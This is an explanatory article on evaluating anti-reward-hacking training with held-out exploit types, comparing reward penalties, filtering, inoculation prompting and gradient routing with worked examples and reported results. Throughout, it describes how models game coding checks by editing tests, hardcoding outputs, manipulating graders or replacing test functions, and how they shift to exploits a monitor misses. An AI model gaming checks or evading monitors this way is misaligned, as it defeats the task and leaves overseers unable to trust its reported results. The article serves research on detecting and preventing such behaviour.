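# Testing anti-reward-hacking training on held-out exploit types

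## What does it mean to hold out an exploit type?

Reward hacking is getting a high score from a task's automatic check without doing what the task's designer intended. Language models can learn to do this during training, and much of the research concerns coding tasks, where a program grades the work. Developers have tried several training changes meant to reduce hacking, and they usually judge a change by counting how often the trained model still hacks. The result depends on which hacks they count. If a model has learned to leave test files alone but still cheats in some other way, a count of edited test files will be zero. Testing on held-out exploit types means counting hacks of a kind that the training change did not cover.

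### How an automatic check rewards a model

In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task, a check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a version that many of the experiments on reward hacking also use. The model writes 16 answers to each question. For a coding problem, a program runs every answer against test cases prepared beforehand. Training then compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

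$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and the advantage $A_i$ sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer, or away from it if negative. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and 4 of the 16 answers pass, each pass has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. When only one answer passes, its advantage is about 3.9, the highest possible in a group of this size. The formula uses only the rewards, so if a problem is too hard for the model and the single passing answer passed by a trick, the trick gets that maximum advantage.

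A check run by a fixed program is still a proxy, though such checks once looked fairly safe. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommended rule-based checks as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because those invite reward hacking. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) compares passing unit tests, a proxy for working code, to user ratings, a proxy for helpful conversation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such checks score only the final answer, not the steps that led to it, so quite different behaviours can earn the same reward.

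### One coding task, three exploits

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives the model a folder with four files: the problem statement, a template for the solution, a list of test cases with their expected outputs, and a script that runs the solution on those cases and reports the result. The model can read, edit and run all four. Suppose the problem is to count the arrangements of some objects under a rule, and the list holds twenty inputs with the right counts. The model can solve the problem honestly by writing a program that counts correctly for any input, but it can also get the same score in three dishonest ways.

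1. Editing the tests. The model changes the list of cases, so that the expected outputs agree with whatever its program prints.
2. Hardcoding the expected outputs. The model leaves the list alone and submits a program that recognises the twenty inputs and prints stored answers.
3. Manipulating the grader. The model leaves the cases alone and interferes with the code that does the scoring, so that a pass comes out whatever the solution does.

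An exploit type is a class of hacks that work in the same way. Editing the tests and hardcoding the answers are different types, and they leave different traces. Comparing the test files before and after the attempt reveals edited tests but misses hardcoded answers, because those are in the solution file, which the model is supposed to change. To catch hardcoded answers, Gabor and colleagues withhold 30% of the test cases (at most ten) and run them afterwards, since a program with stored answers will probably fail on inputs it has no answers for. Withholding test cases is a way to detect hacks, and is easy to confuse with holding out an exploit type, which concerns what the countermeasure covered.

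The boundaries between exploit types are partly a matter of choice. Gabor and colleagues group changes to the test cases and test script together, while *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) separates tampering with evaluation code from tailoring a solution to the visible checks. A researcher who treats edited tests and a manipulated grader as one type has to hold out both or neither.

### The countermeasures

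A countermeasure is any change to training meant to make a model hack less. Several rely on a monitor, a program or model that reads attempts during training and flags suspected hacks. A reward penalty lowers the reward of each flagged attempt. Filtering, which *Steering RL Training* calls screening, drops flagged attempts from the update. Gradient routing, as used in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), lets flagged attempts change only a set of added parameters, which the developers remove after training.

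Other methods work without judging each attempt. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that hacking is allowed or wanted, then drops that instruction at test time. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reasoned that a model that hacks on request is under less pressure to learn hacking as its default. Anthropic used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). Developers can also harden the environment by closing the loophole itself. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using a dedicated hacking agent to probe the training environments, and repairing them until the agent found no more working exploits. Training on values or character aims to teach a model how to behave in general, through examples or written principles. The MiMo developers combined their hardening with alignment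 data in an earlier stage of training, and Anthropic has said that it is expanding its alignment training while repairing or removing environments that reward misbehaviour.

Which exploit types count as trained depends on the method. For penalties, filtering and gradient routing, they are the types the monitor can flag. An inoculation prompt can describe hacking in general or one specific loophole, and *Steering RL Training* tried both. Hardening an environment removes the covered exploits, so a hack rate of zero there is not evidence about the model, which has to be tested where the loophole is still open. If training on values mentions no exploits, every exploit type is held out.

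### New tasks, new exploit types, new domains

Any evaluation of a countermeasure uses something that was absent from training, and the least demanding kind uses new tasks but keeps the same exploit. *Steering RL Training* trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model's answer replace the function that ran the tests. The evaluation kept the loophole but drew the function's name from a list of ten, so that a model that had memorised only one name could not reliably exploit it. A low hack rate in such a test shows that the countermeasure works beyond the training problems, but not what the model would do with a different loophole.

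A test on held-out exploit types keeps the same kind of task but changes how the model can cheat. For example, if the anti-reward-hacking training covered cheating by editing the tests, the evaluation uses coding problems where the model can cheat only by hardcoding outputs or manipulating the grader.

A test on new domains also changes the task. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built three very different environments. The model can overwrite the tests in a coding task, agree with a patient's mistaken guess at the diagnosis in a medical chat, or pad a biography with invented facts. Wong and colleagues applied their lessons about monitor design across the environments but trained separately in each, so they did not test whether a model trained not to hack in one domain also avoids hacking in another.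 In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues tested whether hacking carries over to a new domain, but they did not test a countermeasure. They trained models on demonstrations of hacking in harmless one-turn tasks, then observed them in a multi-turn chess game.

The new-domain test is the most demanding, but its results are harder to interpret because a new domain nearly always brings a new exploit. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target and can also rewrite the code that checks the answer. It then tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where they hacked by hardcoding outputs. Both the task and the exploit had changed, so if the hacking had disappeared, nobody could have told which change was responsible.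 Changing the exploit type within one domain avoids this problem.

### Two senses of "held out"

Researchers hold out exploit types in two ways, and the two lead to different experiments.

One way to hold out an exploit type is to leave it open during training but give the countermeasure a monitor that cannot detect it. Ward and colleagues did this with the number puzzle, for which they list three hacks: replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the check that each number appears only once, and swapping in an easier problem. Every prompt allows all three. Their monitor flags every replaced test and nothing else, so the other two hacks are the held-out types. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning had left the model using each hack occasionally (in 2.0%, 1.6% and 0.8% of attempts, respectively), so reinforcement learning could amplify any of them.

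The other way is to keep the exploit out of training altogether and introduce it only at test time. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed built for this, with about 750 coding problems and 26 exploit types. Each type has its own exploitable checker, and there is one additional, secure checker. A solution that passes the exploitable checker but fails the secure one is a suspected hack. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. They trained the models to hack so they could see how far hacking spreads, but the same split could be used to test a countermeasure by applying it to 13 types and measuring hacking on the rest. A held-out exploit may still have appeared in a model's earlier training, and EleutherAI found that fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked.

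The two designs differ in whether training ever rewarded the held-out exploit. With a blind monitor, training rewarded the exploit every time the model used it, so a high hack rate may come from that reward. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged attempts, for example, the model stopped replacing the test and instead removed the number check on about 26% of attempts. A low hack rate is also ambiguous, because the model may never have found the exploit. If the model first meets the exploit at test time, no reward during the training under study has reinforced it, and the hack rate reflects whatever tendency the model brought to the test.

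The designs also suit different practical questions. A developer who wants to know whether an imperfect monitor is good enough to train with needs the blind-monitor design. A developer worried about what a finished model will do with a loophole nobody foresaw needs exploits that are new at test time. A countermeasure could easily pass one test and fail the other. For example, a model trained with a penalty might learn to avoid exploits fairly generally when every exploit available in training is monitored, but learn to use an unmonitored exploit when one is available and rewarded.

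### Hack rates and the gap between them

The hack rate is the share of attempts, on tasks where an exploit is available, in which the model uses it. A held-out test needs two such rates:

$$H_{\text{trained}} = \frac{\text{attempts that use a trained exploit type}}{\text{attempts on tasks where a trained type is available}}$$

$$H_{\text{held-out}} = \frac{\text{attempts that use a held-out exploit type}}{\text{attempts on tasks where a held-out type is available}}$$

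The gap is $H_{\text{held-out}} - H_{\text{trained}}$. A large gap suggests that the countermeasure did little beyond the types it covered, but checking this requires comparing each hack rate with an untreated baseline, the rate for the same model after the same training without the countermeasure. In an invented example, a treated model uses trained types in 2% of attempts and held-out types in 20%, a gap of 18 points. If the untreated model uses the held-out types in 60% of attempts, the countermeasure reduced hacking of those types by two thirds, even though it never covered them. If the untreated rate is 20%, the countermeasure had no effect on them. If the untreated rate is 5%, the countermeasure increased their use, perhaps by blocking an easier exploit.

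In *Steering RL Training*, Wong and colleagues compare their interventions with three baselines: the model before training, the model trained with the loophole and no intervention, and the model trained with the loophole removed. The model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts before training and hacked in about 79% after training with the loophole and no intervention, so almost all of that hacking came from the training. The model trained without the loophole shows how much honest skill the same training can produce. Comparing an intervention with this baseline shows whether it prevents hacking only by preventing learning. When the exploits are new at test time, the model trained with the loophole and no intervention must also be tested on them. If it rarely uses them, an intervention has almost no hacking to reduce.

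Baselines also help distinguish hacks from honest mistakes. Khalifa and colleagues define a hack on their number puzzle as an attempt that passes the check with a wrong answer. This definition works for their puzzle because a wrong answer can pass only if the model has altered a file. Ordinary tests can accept wrong answers without any tampering. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. In Zhang's own experiments, models produced the same kinds of passing but wrong output before any reinforcement learning. If every wrong answer that passes counts as a hack, a model that never hacks will still have a hack rate above zero.

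A hacking rate also depends on its denominator. Ward and colleagues built six toy environments in which half the prompts allow no hack. They report the rate over prompts where hacking is possible, which is twice the rate over all prompts. Khalifa and colleagues use a narrower denominator on HumanEval, counting only solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails every test would otherwise look perfectly honest. The concern is reasonable, but this rate also changes with the model's ability to solve problems honestly. With 10 hacks and 40 honest passes, the rate is 20%. If honest passes fall to 10, it rises to 50%, even though the number of hacks is the same.

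Tasks for the trained and held-out types should also be about equally hard to solve honestly. Gabor and colleagues found that OpenAI's coding agent Codex hardcoded test cases on 0.7% of 145 well-specified problems, and on four of nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. If the held-out exploits were tested mostly on flawed problems like those nine, their hacking rate could be much higher than that of the trained exploits for reasons unrelated to exploit type.

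Reporting details can also change the measured exploit rate considerably. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports of reward hacking state, among other things, whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs there were, and what rule decided that an attempt was an exploit. In *Steering RL Training*, the untreated model both replaced the test function and solved the problem correctly in 14% of attempts. A rule that counts all attempted hacks includes these and gives a rate of 93%, while a stricter rule gives 79%. Thaman scores correctness and exploit use separately because a run can be both correct and an exploit. Reports should also include the prompt. EleutherAI reports one rate for models told to look for hacks and another for models given only the task. The first is closer to a measure of what a model can do, and the second to a measure of what it tends to do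 unasked, which is what a countermeasure should lower.

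## Why does testing on the trained exploits overstate success?

A reward penalty lowers the reward only for flagged attempts. If the training tasks offer several exploits and the monitor can flag only one, the penalty removes the incentive to use that exploit but leaves the rewards for the others unchanged. The model may respond by doing more honest work or by switching to an exploit that the monitor misses. Testing on the trained exploit cannot distinguish these outcomes, because the model stops using that exploit in both cases.

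### How a penalty on one exploit favours another

For example, a model might make a group of 16 attempts at one coding problem, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Six attempts edit the tests, one hardcodes the expected outputs, one solves the problem honestly and eight fail. Half the group passes, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 1.

If a monitor now flags edited tests and a penalty cancels their reward, only two attempts still score 1. The group's average reward drops from 0.5 to 0.125, and the advantage of the hardcoded attempt rises from 1 to about 2.6. That attempt hasn't changed, but training now pushes the model towards it more than twice as hard because other attempts in the group score less.

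Penalizing one exploit helps every other passing attempt equally, whether honest or not. Which kind grows faster depends largely on how often each occurs. If the model hardcodes successfully in 6 of 100 attempts and solves the problem in 2, training reinforces hardcoding three times as often.

Filtering has a similar effect, even though it doesn't penalize any attempts. Removing the six flagged attempts leaves ten, of which two pass. If training computes the average over those ten, each passing attempt has an advantage of 2.

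Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes the general argument for agents that earn reward by completing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Breaking a rule pays whenever it brings more expected reward, after penalties, than keeping it. For reward hacking, the expected reward of exploit type $e$ is roughly

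$$V_e = s_e R - d_e P$$

where $s_e$ is the chance that the exploit passes the check, $R$ is the reward for passing, $d_e$ is the chance that the monitor flags the exploit, and $P$ is the size of the penalty. An honest attempt earns $s_h R$ on average, where $s_h$ is the chance of solving the problem. If the monitor never flags a certain exploit, $d_e$ is zero and $P$ drops out, so no penalty, however large, makes that exploit less attractive.

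The pattern of a monitor's mistakes matters as well as their number. The coding environment built by Wong and colleagues gives 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. They simulated a monitor with 90% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. A hack then earns 0.5 when caught, nine times out of ten, and 3.5 when missed. That averages 0.8, less than the roughly 1.25 an honest attempt earns, even though the monitor misses a tenth of all hacks. If the monitor instead missed one exploit type every time, that type would earn the full 3.5 on every successful attempt. In their experiments, simulated monitors with random errors suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

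Wong and colleagues also found that a model trained against a monitor can learn to evade it, and that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work during training. Adding easier problems could reduce hacking, which fits the payoff comparison because a model that can solve more of its problems has less to gain from cheating.

### An invented example with three exploits

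Suppose a model trains on coding tasks that leave three exploits open, and each hacked attempt uses exactly one of them. Developers train one copy without a countermeasure and another with a penalty for editing the tests. All the numbers here are invented.

| Share of attempts | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | 40% | 0% |
| Hardcoding the expected outputs | 6% | 22% |
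| Manipulating the grader | 4% | 6% |
| Any hack | 50% | 28% |
| No hack | 50% | 72% |

An evaluation that counts only test editing would show a 100% reduction in hacking, because test editing fell from 40% of attempts to zero. Total hacking fell by 44%, from 50% of attempts to 28%. The penalty did some good, since the share of attempts with no hack rose by 22 percentage points. But the combined rate of the two exploits that the monitor could not flag nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%, which offset the other 18 points of the drop in test editing.

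The monitor's record would also mislead the developers. It catches 40 of every 50 hacks, or 80%, in the untreated model's attempts, which sounds adequate, but it catches none in the treated model's attempts. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that is useful for catching hacking at the beginning of training may later stop detecting it.

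The rates in the table also depend on which exploits were available together. The untreated model hardcodes in only 6% of attempts partly because it more often edits the tests instead. If the test environment blocked test editing, the same model might hardcode far more often, and the penalty would then look less harmful, or even helpful. To measure a switch between exploits, evaluators therefore need to leave all of them open for both models and report the total rate as well as the separate rates.

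### Comparisons on a single exploit

Much of the evidence that countermeasures work comes from environments with one loophole. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared inoculation prompting and two ways of acting on a monitor's flags in coding and medical-chat environments. The best interventions brought performance close to that of models trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. Results varied a good deal between training runs, and imperfect monitors made hacking harder to mitigate.

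These results help show whether a countermeasure can suppress a hack it covers while the model keeps learning the task, which is not trivial. But each environment had one intended loophole, so a model that stopped using it had no other known exploit to switch to.

### The switch in a number puzzle

The number-puzzle experiment by Ward and colleagues shows the switch most clearly. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, returned both its solution and the test that checked it. The monitor flagged replaced tests but missed the other two hacks, which were removing the rule about using each number once and swapping in an easier puzzle.

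With no intervention, the model learned to replace the test on most attempts. Two of the three training runs collapsed, and the model's ability to solve the puzzle honestly fell far below its starting level. With the penalty, the model switched to removing the number rule, which it did on about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made no qualitative difference, as the payoff formula predicts for an exploit that the monitor never flags.

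A developer with only this monitor might have concluded that the model did not hack. Ward and colleagues scored the trained models using only information such a developer would have, namely the reward from the exploitable check minus twice the rate of flagged hacks. Excluding their own method, the best-scoring model was one trained with the penalty, and it hacked on 28% of attempts. Unflagged hacks raise this score because they earn full reward from the check without being penalised. Choosing among models by their results on the trained exploit can thus favour a model that has switched to hacks the monitor misses.

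The penalty's coverage was more at fault than the penalty itself. When Khalifa and colleagues, who designed the puzzle, gave their penalties access to whether an attempt was really a hack, honest performance recovered and kept improving throughout training. They used a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the same sort of penalty on the same puzzle worked well when it covered every hack but left a lot of hacking when it covered only one type.

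Ward and colleagues then tested the trained models on LeetCode programming problems in a similar two-file format. A model could cheat on these problems by hardcoding the answers to the visible tests, which was impossible in the number puzzle. The table shows the share of attempts that used each exploit.

| Training on the number puzzle | Tests replaced by ones that always pass | Hardcoded answers |
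|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| No intervention | 19.2% | 31.2% |
| Reward penalty | 0.4% | 28.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| Gradient routing, after removal of the added parameters | 0.1% | 7.6% |

The penalty's effect on the trained exploit carried over almost completely to the new problems, where the model replaced the tests in 0.4% of attempts, compared with 19.2% with no intervention. Hardcoding was about as common with the penalty as without it, and roughly three times as common as before reinforcement learning. The hardcoding rate with the penalty is a rough estimate, with a standard error of 10 points over three runs, so the penalty may have reduced hardcoding moderately. Even so, an evaluation that counted only replaced tests would have shown near-perfect success on problems where the model hacked more than a quarter of the time.

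### Six toy environments with known blind spots

One puzzle might be a special case, so Ward and colleagues repeated the comparison in their six toy environments with SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter model. Each environment has an honest task, a hack that earns extra reward, and a monitor that misses some forms of the hack.

| Honest task | Hack that earns extra reward | Forms the monitor misses |
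|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase | Repeating it more than once | Repeats with other words in between |
| Add two numbers | Inserting "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Any of these words without "indeed" |
| Sort a list of digits | Copying the list unsorted | Copies with other characters between the digits |
| Answer questions about household objects | Inserting the same four words | "Indeed" on its own |
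| Answer questions about cities | Inserting the same four words | Any of these words without "indeed" |
| Answer questions about objects in a given persona | Inserting flattering words such as "lovely" | Flattery without the word "beautiful" |

The clearest example is the environment with household objects. When asked for the colour of a banana, the model earns 1.0 for answering that it is yellow and 1.1 for answering that it is "actually" or "indeed" yellow. With no intervention, the model learned to use both words often. Flagged answers lost 10 points, which reduced the score for the "actually" answer to −8.9. The "indeed" answer, which wasn't flagged, still earned 1.1, slightly more than the plain answer, and the trained model consistently said "indeed".

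Filtering led to the same outcome as the penalty. Averaged over the six environments, models trained with either method still hacked at high rates, almost exclusively in forms the monitor missed. Dropping the flagged attempts from training stopped reinforcing the form of the hack that the monitor caught, but the form it missed still earned extra reward.

These hacks are small variations on one behaviour, closer to different wordings of an exploit than to different exploit types. The experiments show that a model can learn very precisely where a monitor's coverage ends. They are weaker evidence about whether a model will switch between strategies as different as editing a test and hardcoding an answer. The number puzzle is better evidence about that.

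### Inoculation prompting

An inoculation prompt leaves the reward unchanged, so it does not raise the reward for one exploit relative to another. Ward and colleagues tried several prompts on the number puzzle. Some permitted or ordered the model to replace the test, and others described hacking in general terms. They reported the most successful prompt. That prompt reduced hacking without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer puzzles honestly than with gradient routing. Preventative steering, which during training adds a pattern of internal activity associated with hacking and afterwards removes it, also reduced hacking only partially.

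Inoculation did much better in a variant where only half the prompts allowed hacking, matching gradient routing on both hack rate and honest performance. This is probably because the model could keep practising the real task on the prompts without a loophole, however much it hacked on the rest. In the original version, every prompt has a loophole, so a model given permission to hack may hardly practise the task at all. Khalifa and colleagues saw an extreme case of this in their own experiments on the puzzle. Inoculation nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the instruction, but with their stricter prompt the model's honest success during training fell to zero.

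Inoculation prompting can therefore look better or worse than a penalty depending on how many training tasks have loopholes, which presumably varies across real training environments. The 23% hardcoding rate on LeetCode comes from the original version of the puzzle and might be lower after training on the variant.

### Routing the updates instead of changing the reward

Ward and colleagues call their version of gradient routing Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning, or GRAFT. The reward stays as it was. They freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters to every layer. One, the retain adapter, is meant to hold the skills that the developer wants. The other, the forget adapter, is meant to hold hacking. For Qwen3-8B the two together are about 0.7% of the size of the base model. Training repeats these steps:

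1. The model attempts the tasks with both adapters switched on, and the check scores the attempts.
2. The monitor reads each attempt. An unflagged attempt updates both adapters.
3. A flagged attempt updates only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. The model also attempts some tasks with only the retain adapter switched on, and these attempts update only that adapter. Ward and colleagues call this the anchor environment. For the number puzzle they used LeetCode problems with no loophole.

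After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter and deploys what is left. In symbols, the two updates are

$$g_R = \frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\theta_R}\left[\ell_{\text{unflagged}} + 0\cdot\ell_{\text{flagged}} + \ell_{\text{anchor}}\right]$$

$$g_F = \frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\theta_F}\left[\ell_{\text{unflagged}} + 2\cdot\ell_{\text{flagged}}\right]$$

where $\theta_R$ and $\theta_F$ are the parameters of the retain and forget adapters, each $\ell$ is the usual training loss summed over the attempts of that kind, and $N$ is the total number of attempts.

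The factor of 2 is meant to keep the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. A flagged attempt updates one adapter instead of the usual two, which on its own would halve the push towards flagged hacks. Unflagged hacks would keep their full push, so the model could drift towards them. Doubling the remaining update makes the two pushes equal again. During training the model can then hack in whatever way is easiest, which is usually one the monitor can flag.

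On the number puzzle, the model with both adapters replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter cut hacking of all types to 1.6%, below the model's 4.7% rate before reinforcement learning. Honest performance ended about 16 points above its starting level. When the researchers kept both adapters but did not route the updates, deleting one adapter still left hacking at about 22%, so most of the reduction came from the routing rather than from deleting parameters.

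In the toy environments, models trained with GRAFT hacked less than those trained with any baseline, although GRAFT included a small amount of penalty there. The anchor attempts, a fifth of all attempts, came from the same hackable environment and lost reward if flagged. They were few enough that the model did not learn to exploit the blind spot.

### Why did deletion also remove hacks that the monitor missed?

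Training on an unflagged hack updates both adapters, so the retain adapter could in principle learn it. Ward and colleagues suggest three mechanisms that might limit this, and the evidence for them differs between experiments.

The simplest explanation is that the model never takes up the unflagged hacks because it already earns its reward from a flagged one. This happened in the number puzzle. The model did not remove the number rule more often as training went on, so the deletion had no learned habit to remove. This result is good for a developer, but it depends on the model finding a flagged exploit and staying with it.

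This cannot be the whole explanation, because in some of the toy environments the model used unflagged hacks throughout training and still stopped hacking once the forget adapter was removed. A second possibility resembles inoculation prompting. If the forget adapter has already made all kinds of hacking likely, an unflagged hack causes only a small update. A third possibility is that the forget adapter absorbs most of the update. Once it contains features useful for hacking in general, training may strengthen those instead of building new ones in the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and say that inoculation alone does not seem to explain everything they saw.

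Both explanations depend on the forget adapter learning something broader than the flagged exploit, and the LeetCode test provides some direct evidence that it did. With both adapters on, the model hardcoded answers in 30.8% of attempts, although this had never been possible in the number puzzle. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate to 7.6%. The anchor environment, which used loophole-free problems of the same kind, may partly explain the low final rate, but a model trained without routing still hardcoded answers in 19% of attempts.

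Ward and colleagues also tried five prompt formats that differed more from the training format. Hardcoding carried over to only one, where the model could see the tests but not edit them. In the other four, the model with both adapters hacked at nearly the same rate as before training, so there was hardly any transferred hacking to delete.

The method also failed outright when the researchers swapped the flagged and unflagged words in the addition environment, where the final model hacked on about 60% of attempts. The method worked in two other environments after the same swap, which Ward and colleagues attribute to the monitor still catching a substantial share of hacks there. The starting rates give this explanation some support, since after the swap the monitor would have caught about a fifth of the model's initial hacks in addition, compared with two fifths and two thirds in the other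 two. But the monitor for household objects also caught only a fifth of hacks at the start, and GRAFT worked there, so the starting share cannot be the only factor.

### What GRAFT costs, and where it remains untested

GRAFT often taught the intended task less well than a reward penalty did. One reason is that unflagged honest attempts update both adapters, so deletion can remove some of the useful skill along with the hacking. A more serious problem arises if the model with both adapters hacks on every attempt, because training then has no honest behaviour to reinforce. This happened in a version of the sorting task where the model did not distinguish prompts that rewarded hacking from those that did not. A penalty did slightly better there because it gave the model an incentive to sort honestly on the flagged prompts.

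The anchor environment may also be hard to supply, because a developer who could guarantee that an environment had no loopholes would need the method less. Leaving it out made no significant difference on the number puzzle, but in two of the toy environments, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero without it.

All the reinforcement learning experiments used single-turn tasks, models of at most 8 billion parameters, and monitors that follow simple fixed rules. Hu and colleagues describe the results as limited to small models and simple monitors. A language model used as a monitor would have less clearly defined blind spots, and these experiments don't show how routing would behave with one.

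Ward and colleagues ran one experiment at a larger scale, with Qwen3-32B and Terminal Wrench, a dataset of coding-agent attempts. They trained the model to imitate recorded attempts, half of which contained hacks, and marked 20% of the hacked ones for routing. On 99 new tasks, with a prompt that told the model to look for exploits, the GRAFT model never hacked. The untrained model and a model trained on data with every hack removed each hacked on about 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, the differences were small. They also did only one training run for each method.

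The experiment shows that GRAFT can work when a monitor catches only a fifth of hacks. The researchers chose that 20% at random, so common kinds of hack in the dataset would normally appear among both the marked and unmarked examples. The result therefore does not show what would happen with held-out exploit types, where the monitor catches every instance of some types and none of the others. Marking whole types and leaving others unmarked would answer that question with the same data.

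### How often do models switch?

Nobody has a good estimate of how often penalizing one exploit makes a model switch to undetected ones in ordinary training. Ward and colleagues chose environments and monitors in which this happens, so their results show that the switch can occur and can be large, but the 26% on the number puzzle may not be a typical rate. A penalty on one exploit might lead mostly to honest work in an environment where the unflagged exploits are hard to find or honest solutions are easy.

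Evidence from a different setting suggests that the problem extends beyond these experiments. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated social systems, including pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, and added patches as the models found loopholes. In five of these environments, run for 100 rounds, the best scores mostly came early, but the models kept finding new loopholes until the end. In the patent and credit card environments, many patches addressed the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism working, so the models adapted to the wording of each patch and kept the underlying exploit. A test based on the old wording would have missed the adapted exploit, even though it was of the same type.

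If models switch to new exploits when old ones are penalised, one response is to keep updating the penalties. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) introduces Dynalize, which looks for new hacking patterns during training and adds penalties for them. The paper applies it to clinical counselling and creative writing, where a learned model of human preferences supplies the reward. With Dynalize, training stayed useful for longer and the final responses were better than with the preference model alone. Retraining the preference model on the patterns already found did not prevent hacking, although its accuracy on the usual test set was practically unchanged, at 78.6% against 78.5%.

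Updating the penalties improves on a fixed list by shortening the time for which a new hack can earn reward. But Dynalize can penalise a pattern only after it has begun to appear in the model's responses. Every penalised pattern also becomes a trained exploit, so a held-out test has to use exploits that were never penalised.

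## Does hacking, or restraint, learned on some exploits carry over to others?

When a model first encounters an exploit after training, its behaviour depends on what it learned from other exploits. Rewarding some kinds of cheating during training may make the model more likely to cheat in new ways, while penalising some may make it more likely to do new tasks honestly.

Most experiments have tested whether hacking spreads from some exploits to others. Far fewer have tested the spread of restraint, a tendency to leave an available exploit alone. The experiments give only patchy support for treating evidence about one as evidence about the other.

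### Hacking on exploit types that training left out

The clearest evidence comes from djinn, an EleutherAI testbed with 13 training and 13 held-out exploit types, because the exploit type changes while the tasks stay similar. Each problem description contains a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. The table shows how often two open models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, used the held-out exploit types after fine-tuning on 371 examples.

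| Model | Told to look for exploits | Given only the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |

The ability to hack carried over to held-out exploit types in both models, but only GPT-OSS also became more inclined to hack without being asked. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's hack rate on these types only when the prompt asked for hacks, whereas it raised GPT-OSS's rate whether or not the prompt asked for them.

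Qwen is therefore a poor subject for testing countermeasures, because there are less than 5 percentage points of unprompted hacking to remove. EleutherAI had already found Qwen models hard to train to hack. During reinforcement learning on the 8B and 14B versions, hacking grew about five times more slowly than reward, and many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that a weak checker had accepted.

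In a follow-up on early signs of hacking, EleutherAI generated 1,200 problems and split 24 exploit types into 14 for training and 10 for testing. GPT-OSS 20B's hack rate on the test types rose from about 0.03% near the start of fine-tuning to 61%. This is hard to trust as evidence of much stronger carryover to held-out exploits, because the write-up is inconsistent about the fine-tuning data. One passage describes fine-tuning on the training exploits, and another describes fine-tuning on the 611 problems in the test split. The reported epoch counts fit 611 problems better than the 674 in the training split.

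Some of the training types are also nearly identical to test types. In one training type, the checker skips its tests if the program's comments contain a certain marker, and one of the test types works almost the same way. A model that carries a trick from one to the other has learned little about cheating in general. The first djinn experiment also used 26 exploit types from this testbed, so it may have had nearly identical types on both sides of its split too.

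The follow-up also looked at the model's reasoning before each hack. The reasoning contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass" for 62.5% of the 56 hacks at an early checkpoint, and for 16.7% of the 192 hacks at a later one. The early hacks looked accidental, and the model seemed to cheat on purpose only later. A hack rate can therefore start to rise before the model shows any sign of having decided to cheat.

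### From mild hacks to serious ones

Older experiments tested whether minor cheating leads to worse cheating. In 2024, researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo by expert iteration, in which they repeatedly sampled five answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one. The four training datasets rewarded faults that real models already show, such as agreeing with the user's stated opinion. After 15 rounds, the model hacked 2.6 times as often on four other datasets, where cheating could do more damage. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on an email task to 19 points on a task of choosing between pieces of code.

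All of those tasks were multiple-choice and easy to hack, and every prompt in the expert-iteration run rewarded bad behaviour. Real training environments contain far fewer loopholes. The experiment showed that hacking can spread through reward alone, without demonstrations, but it gives little evidence of how fast that would happen in ordinary training.

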